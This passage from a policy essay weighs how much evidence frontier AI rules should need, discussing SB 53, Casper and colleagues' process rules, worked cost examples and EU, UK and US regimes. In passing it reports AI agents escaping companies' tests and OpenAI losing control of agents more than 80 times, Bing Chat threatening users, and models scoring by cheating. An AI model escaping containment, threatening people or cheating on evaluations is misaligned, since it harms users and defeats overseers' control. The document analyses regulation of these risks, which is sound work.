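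Trends can also justify early preparation if it would cost little should the forecast prove wrong. A government could build harder test tasks before models master the current ones, or recruit volunteers for an uplift trial before a model reaches the screening threshold. It will have spent some money too early if progress slows, but if it waits for the capability to appear, the trial may not finish until several newer models are in use.

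A trend can't predict when a specific harm will occur. Even if a legislator knew exactly when models would reach a 40-hour horizon, an attack would also depend on whether somebody wanted to carry it out, could get past the safeguards, and chose a poorly defended target. Defenders will have better models by then too. Tying a duty to a measured result is therefore safer than tying it to a predicted date. A rule could require stricter cyber testing once a model's horizon passes 40 hours, provided it also specifies the tasks, the success rate and how to score cheating.

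## How evidence is turned into rules

Tests, audits and incident reports can't settle how much evidence a rule should need. Because AI changes so fast, regulators who act early may lock in a measure that doesn't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues, who reviewed California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call this the evidence dilemma. Much of the argument about it is over the burden of proof, meaning whether supporters of a rule must show that frontier models are dangerous or developers must show that their models are safe enough.

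### The case for evidence first

The dispute was sharpest in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but objected that the bill would restrict every use of frontier AI alike and didn't suit how fast the technology changes. In his veto statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis".

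*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes other advocates of this position before criticising it. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of how likely artificial general intelligence is to cause a catastrophe are meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

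Seventeen researchers took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), demanding a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. On that view, a ban on releasing a model needs much better evidence than a requirement to register it.

The best argument for this position is that a mistaken rule can delay useful products, burden small developers more than large ones, and direct scarce experts to the wrong danger. The 2025 biology trial gives this argument some support, because a legislator who had relied on benchmark scores alone might have overestimated the danger. But the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, so it is a poor basis for confidence that the danger is either high or low.

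The position is weaker on who should produce the evidence. Measuring marginal risk takes trials, money and access to models, most of which developers control. Unless someone is required to run the trials, legislators who wait for the results may wait indefinitely.

### Why a high bar can hide some risks

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, so policymakers who act only on what researchers have already shown will keep neglecting the risks that the evidence underrepresents.

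Companies can choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. OpenAI did publish a report on the Hugging Face attack in 2026, so disclosure can improve, but OpenAI still decided what to redact.

Some harms are easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements. Finding subtler biases in the concepts it associates with different groups of people takes far more work, and these biases can remain after a developer has trained the model to avoid the obvious ones.

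A new kind of failure has no record before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the earlier calculation for clean records, nine safe flights rule out only a failure rate above about 28% per flight, with 95% confidence. The engineers had found the flights much more reassuring than that.

Industry also does much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies. A policymaker would want to know about these ties, even though they don't make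 the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

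They propose 15 goals for such rules:

- **An institution:** a government body that studies AI risks and evaluates systems.
- **Records from developers:** registration of models, basic facts about each model, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, use of computing power, and shutdown procedures.
- **Ways to use the records:** access for regulators and, with redactions, the public; and courts that can compare a developer's records with those of its peers.
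- **Other sources of information:** labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15 and partly met five more. The United States fully met only one, because it had a government institute.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that leading developers had already promised to do much of this. That is convincing for registration, which takes little more than a form, but less so for independent risk assessments, which can occupy scarce specialists for weeks. Another objection is that the records could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that it should.

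Compulsory records also reduce the incentive to leave safety concerns undocumented. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write these concerns down, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice looks safer in its records than one whose engineers report problems honestly. If every developer has to keep the same records, honest developers are at less of a disadvantage.

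### Tobacco, the ozone layer and gene splicing

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence-based AI policy with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.

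The comparison fits in some respects, because the companies that would bear the cost of a rule hold much of the data, fund research and gain from delay. Outsiders may see little of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, recently removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's report, although it had a plausible commercial reason.

But the evidence about tobacco was much stronger. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, after researchers had compared the death rates of large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. The industry was disputing evidence of deaths that had already occurred. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so the tobacco case is more useful as a warning about how companies behave than as a guide to how likely one is.

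The ozone layer is a closer match. In 1974, chemists predicted that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. The United States acted on that prediction in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. It started by banning most CFC sprays, which were fairly easy to replace. But the prediction rested on chemical reactions that anyone could test in a laboratory, and forecasts about AI have no such foundation.

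These cases also share a selection problem, because people remember warnings that came true. With gene splicing, the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974, and American guidelines of 1976 allowed the research to continue under strict containment. Officials relaxed the guidelines within a few years as experience grew. Early caution did limited damage there because the rules let scientists keep learning and were easy to loosen.

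### What should count as evidence

Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also use theory and forecasts. AI regulators would have to ignore any harm that hasn't happened yet if they accepted only trials, but their standard would exclude nothing if they accepted any plausible story.

Medicine deals with uncertain evidence partly by grading it. The GRADE system rates how confident doctors can be in the studies behind a recommendation, so a weak recommendation can be labelled as one. AI policy has no equally established system. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, serves part of this purpose by summarizing what experts know and where they disagree.

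Regulators can already roughly grade the evidence for different harms. AI-assisted scams and sexual images made without consent are established harms. The evidence on hacking comes from both controlled tests and real break-ins, while the evidence on biological attacks consists of high benchmark scores and an inconclusive trial. The evidence on loss of control was mostly experimental until 2026, when agents escaped from several companies' tests. Those escapes are strong evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that such a failure will kill people.

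Governments can also make evidence easier to produce. A researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service and could lose their account or face legal action. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who do this in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Computer security researchers already have some such protection. Developers could reasonably ask for conditions, since an attacker might otherwise claim to be doing research.

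A government can require some precautions without knowing how much risk AI adds, because they are worth taking either way. For example, when companies that make DNA to order check what they are selling and to whom, they make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker uses a chatbot.

### When is it worth waiting?

A small example separates the parts of the dispute that depend on facts from those that depend on how governments work. Suppose an attack would cost society 100, and a rule that costs 10 a year would prevent 80% of the expected loss. The legislator thinks the yearly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 1% or 30%.

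The average chance is 15.5%, so the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 15.5 = 12.4 a year. Subtracting the cost of 10 leaves a net benefit of 2.4 a year from acting now.

If the chance were 30%, the rule would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14 a year, and a legislator who knew this would adopt it. If the chance were 1%, the rule would lose 9.2 a year, and the legislator would not adopt it. Deciding after learning the true chance is therefore worth 14 a year half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 7 a year.

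Now suppose a study can find the true chance in one year. The table leaves out the cost of the study.

| Choice | First year | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and never study | 2.4 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Act now, study, and repeal the rule if it isn't needed | 2.4 | 7 | 30.4 |

Acting while studying is best only if the legislator can repeal the rule and the rule doesn't block the study. Under those conditions, it adds a year of protection and gives up nothing later. A ban on releasing models might block the study by leaving no usage data to examine. If it did, acting would be worth only 12, much less than waiting.

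If a rule is hard to repeal, that is another reason to wait. There is a 50% chance that the rule is unnecessary, and an unnecessary rule that stays in force for four more years loses 4 × 9.2 = 36.8. If an unnecessary rule has more than about a 13% chance of staying in force after the study, the expected loss exceeds the 2.4 gained in the first year. People who have watched useless regulations last for decades can therefore reasonably prefer to wait.

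Governments can be slow to pass rules as well as to repeal them. If the study finds a 30% chance and the legislature takes another year to act, the delay loses 14. That happens in half of cases, so waiting is worth 7 less than the table shows.

Irreparable harm changes the answer much more. Suppose an attack in the first year would cause a loss of 100 in each of the five years, or 500 in total. The rule would then prevent an expected loss of 0.8 × 15.5% × 500 = 62 in its first year, or 52 after subtracting its cost. Even if the legislator could never repeal the rule, four unnecessary years would cost at most 40, or 20 after allowing for the 50% chance that the rule is needed, so acting first is clearly better.

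The decision also depends on the legislator's starting probabilities. Without further study, the rule is worth adopting only if the legislator gives the 30% figure at least about a 40% chance of being right. A legislator who considers it less likely than that can reasonably oppose the rule for now. Waiting to see what happens is a poor substitute for a study, because a first year without an attack lowers the chance that 30% is right only from 50% to about 41%.

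### SB 53, a law designed to produce evidence

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", which shaped SB 53, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law mainly requires disclosure, so it resembles the rule in the example that imposes little burden and helps with the study.

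National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes developers' duties under the act. Large developers must review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. Before they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including models the public may never see. All frontier developers must report incidents and give employees a way to raise concerns.

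The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about compliance, or doesn't report an incident.

The state therefore receives much more information than before, but it has few ways to check it. Suppose a developer's framework promises a month of biological testing, but its staff stop after a week. If the published report doesn't mention the length of the test, officials will probably find out only if an employee tells them. Soon after the law passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

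This gap resulted partly from compromises made to pass the law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. SB 53 dropped the outside audits in SB 1047. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that they might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

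Outsiders can hardly judge how much evidence the law produced in its first year. The law exempts incident reports, assessments of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the companies involved.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. The suit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, under areas of law much older and broader than SB 53. According to Associated Press' *California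 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found, and pointed to the reports it had published. No court has ruled on the claims.

Singer and colleagues published their review six days before the lawsuit. They regard SB 53 as a first step and recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing its successors. They also argue that the state's early decisions on how to apply the law will shape its approach for years. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and this is disclosed in the review, as Casper and colleagues would want.

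### California's proposed next step

The incidents of 2026 changed the politics of AI safety rules. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed California's earlier efforts, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Newsom issued an order asking experts to consider several changes, including redefining critical safety incidents to include cases like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order also brought forward some deadlines in California's new audit laws by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

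The resulting recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI in developing new AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

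These proposals would cover three of Casper and colleagues' goals that SB 53 largely leaves out: independent assessments, records of computing power and tested shutdown procedures. They would also shift the burden of proving compliance to companies, and a court could make this proof a condition of further development, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He supports the plan but expects companies to challenge parts of it in court, for example as a restriction on free speech or a denial of due process.

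None of this is law. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office.

Newsom vetoed audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024 and asked for both in 2026. People who want evidence before rules can argue that policy should work this way, because he changed his position when the evidence changed. Their critics can reply that the evidence came from attacks on real organisations, and that California will have lost more than two years in which it could have trained auditors and tested shutdown procedures. The critics have the better case on those preparations, which would have been useful under almost any later rule. The two years of evidence made more difference for a cap on AI research, because in 2024 little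 evidence showed how fast AI could speed up its own development.

### Europe, Britain and the US federal government

| | Duties on frontier developers | How officials get evidence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding | Can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Binding, mainly on disclosure | Developers' reports, whistleblowers and investigations | $1 million per violation |
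| UK | No law specific to frontier models | UK AISI tests models with developers' cooperation | None |
| US federal government | Voluntary | NIST's testing centre examines models under agreements | None |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

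The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who have to argue that a model above the computing threshold doesn't carry such a risk. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of late November 2026, the power to impose fines is less than four months old, so it is too early to judge whether the threat of fines has changed how developers test.

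Britain produces some of the most detailed public evidence on frontier models but has no equivalent way to act on it. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues described the British approach as non-statutory and thought draft legislation might follow within a few months. UK AISI still relies on developers' cooperation. That probably helps it work closely with them, but a company that dislikes one result could refuse the next test.

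The US administration has favoured voluntary measures such as the White House accord. Members of both parties have proposed bills requiring audits, incident reports and tests before release, but Congress had passed none of them by late November, when Tam reviewed them in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The Democrats' gains in that month's elections may not be enough to change this. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin gives them at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, are more likely to attract that much support.

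### Rules that respond to evidence

Legislators can write a rule so that it changes as evidence arrives. The methods for doing this need different kinds of evidence, and people who dislike the likely result can interfere with each of them.

| Method | Evidence it needs | How someone could capture or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Compliance records, incidents and costs since the rule began | Officials write the review and legislators ignore it |
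| Sunset clause, which ends a rule unless legislators renew it | Signs that the rule has prevented harm | Opponents only have to stall the renewal |
| Threshold that updates | Trends in models' abilities and training efficiency | Developers lobby for the trend that suits them |
| Pilot | A comparison with companies outside the pilot | Only careful companies volunteer, or the pilot never ends |
| Duty triggered by a test result | A valid test, with rules for elicitation and scoring | The developer tests late, tests badly or disputes the score |

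A review date is the easiest provision to pass because it commits nobody to a change. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, such as which models the law covers, but the legislature has to adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general make the changes directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That would have been faster, but it would have given one elected official a lot of power over who has to comply. A compromise would be to let the department's recommendations take effect after 90 days unless the legislature rejects them.

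A sunset clause reduces the risk that a useless rule survives, but it creates the risk that a necessary one lapses. In the worked example, a year without a necessary rule loses 14, compared with 9.2 for a year with an unnecessary one, so the clause does more harm than good if both mistakes are equally likely. It also puts successful rules at a disadvantage, because a rule that prevents incidents leaves its supporters with few incidents to point to. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to expensive restrictions than to cheap reporting duties, since the legislature will need the reports to decide on renewal.

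Lawmakers can set a threshold by formula or leave it to an official's judgement. A formula is harder to change through lobbying once it is law, but it can stop reflecting what models can do. This happens with a threshold based on computing power when efficiency improves faster or slower than expected. An official can adjust the threshold, but needs independent data on what models below it can do. If the only data comes from developers who want to stay below the threshold, it will probably end up too high.

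Pilots are hard to run for frontier AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator can't learn much by applying a new rule to half of them and comparing the two groups. Comparing states doesn't solve this. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and California so far doesn't, but the same companies sell the same models in both. If the audits make a model safer in Illinois, it will be safer in California too, and the comparison will show no effect. Pilots are more useful for finding out what an audit costs, how long it takes and which records the auditors can't get.

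People who disagree about the future can still agree on a duty that is triggered by a test result. Someone who expects models to have dangerous hacking abilities next year and someone who thinks they never will can agree today on what should happen if a model passes a certain test. The sceptic gives up little by agreeing, because they believe the duty will never apply.

A developer can avoid such a duty by avoiding the test result that would trigger it. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating, so a developer could argue for months about which figure counts. A legislator can reduce the incentive to stall by making the duty apply automatically if there is no valid result by a fixed date, which gives the developer a reason to run a good test quickly.

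According to CalMatters, a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The November recommendations suggest that California consider assigning auditors itself, which would matter most for tests that trigger expensive duties.

California's proposed shutdown power is an extreme version of a triggered duty. Officials could issue an emergency order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, before any court review, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. These limits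 make the order easier to reverse, in line with the worked example's advice for cases where evidence is thin and the possible harm is permanent. However, the most important evidence would be in the developer's own logs. Under the proposals, licensed evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings. Without those findings, officials might learn of an emergency too late to use the power.

Legislators also need to agree on triggers well before they expect to use them. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect the day the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. At METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, models' time horizons would roughly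 double in those three months.
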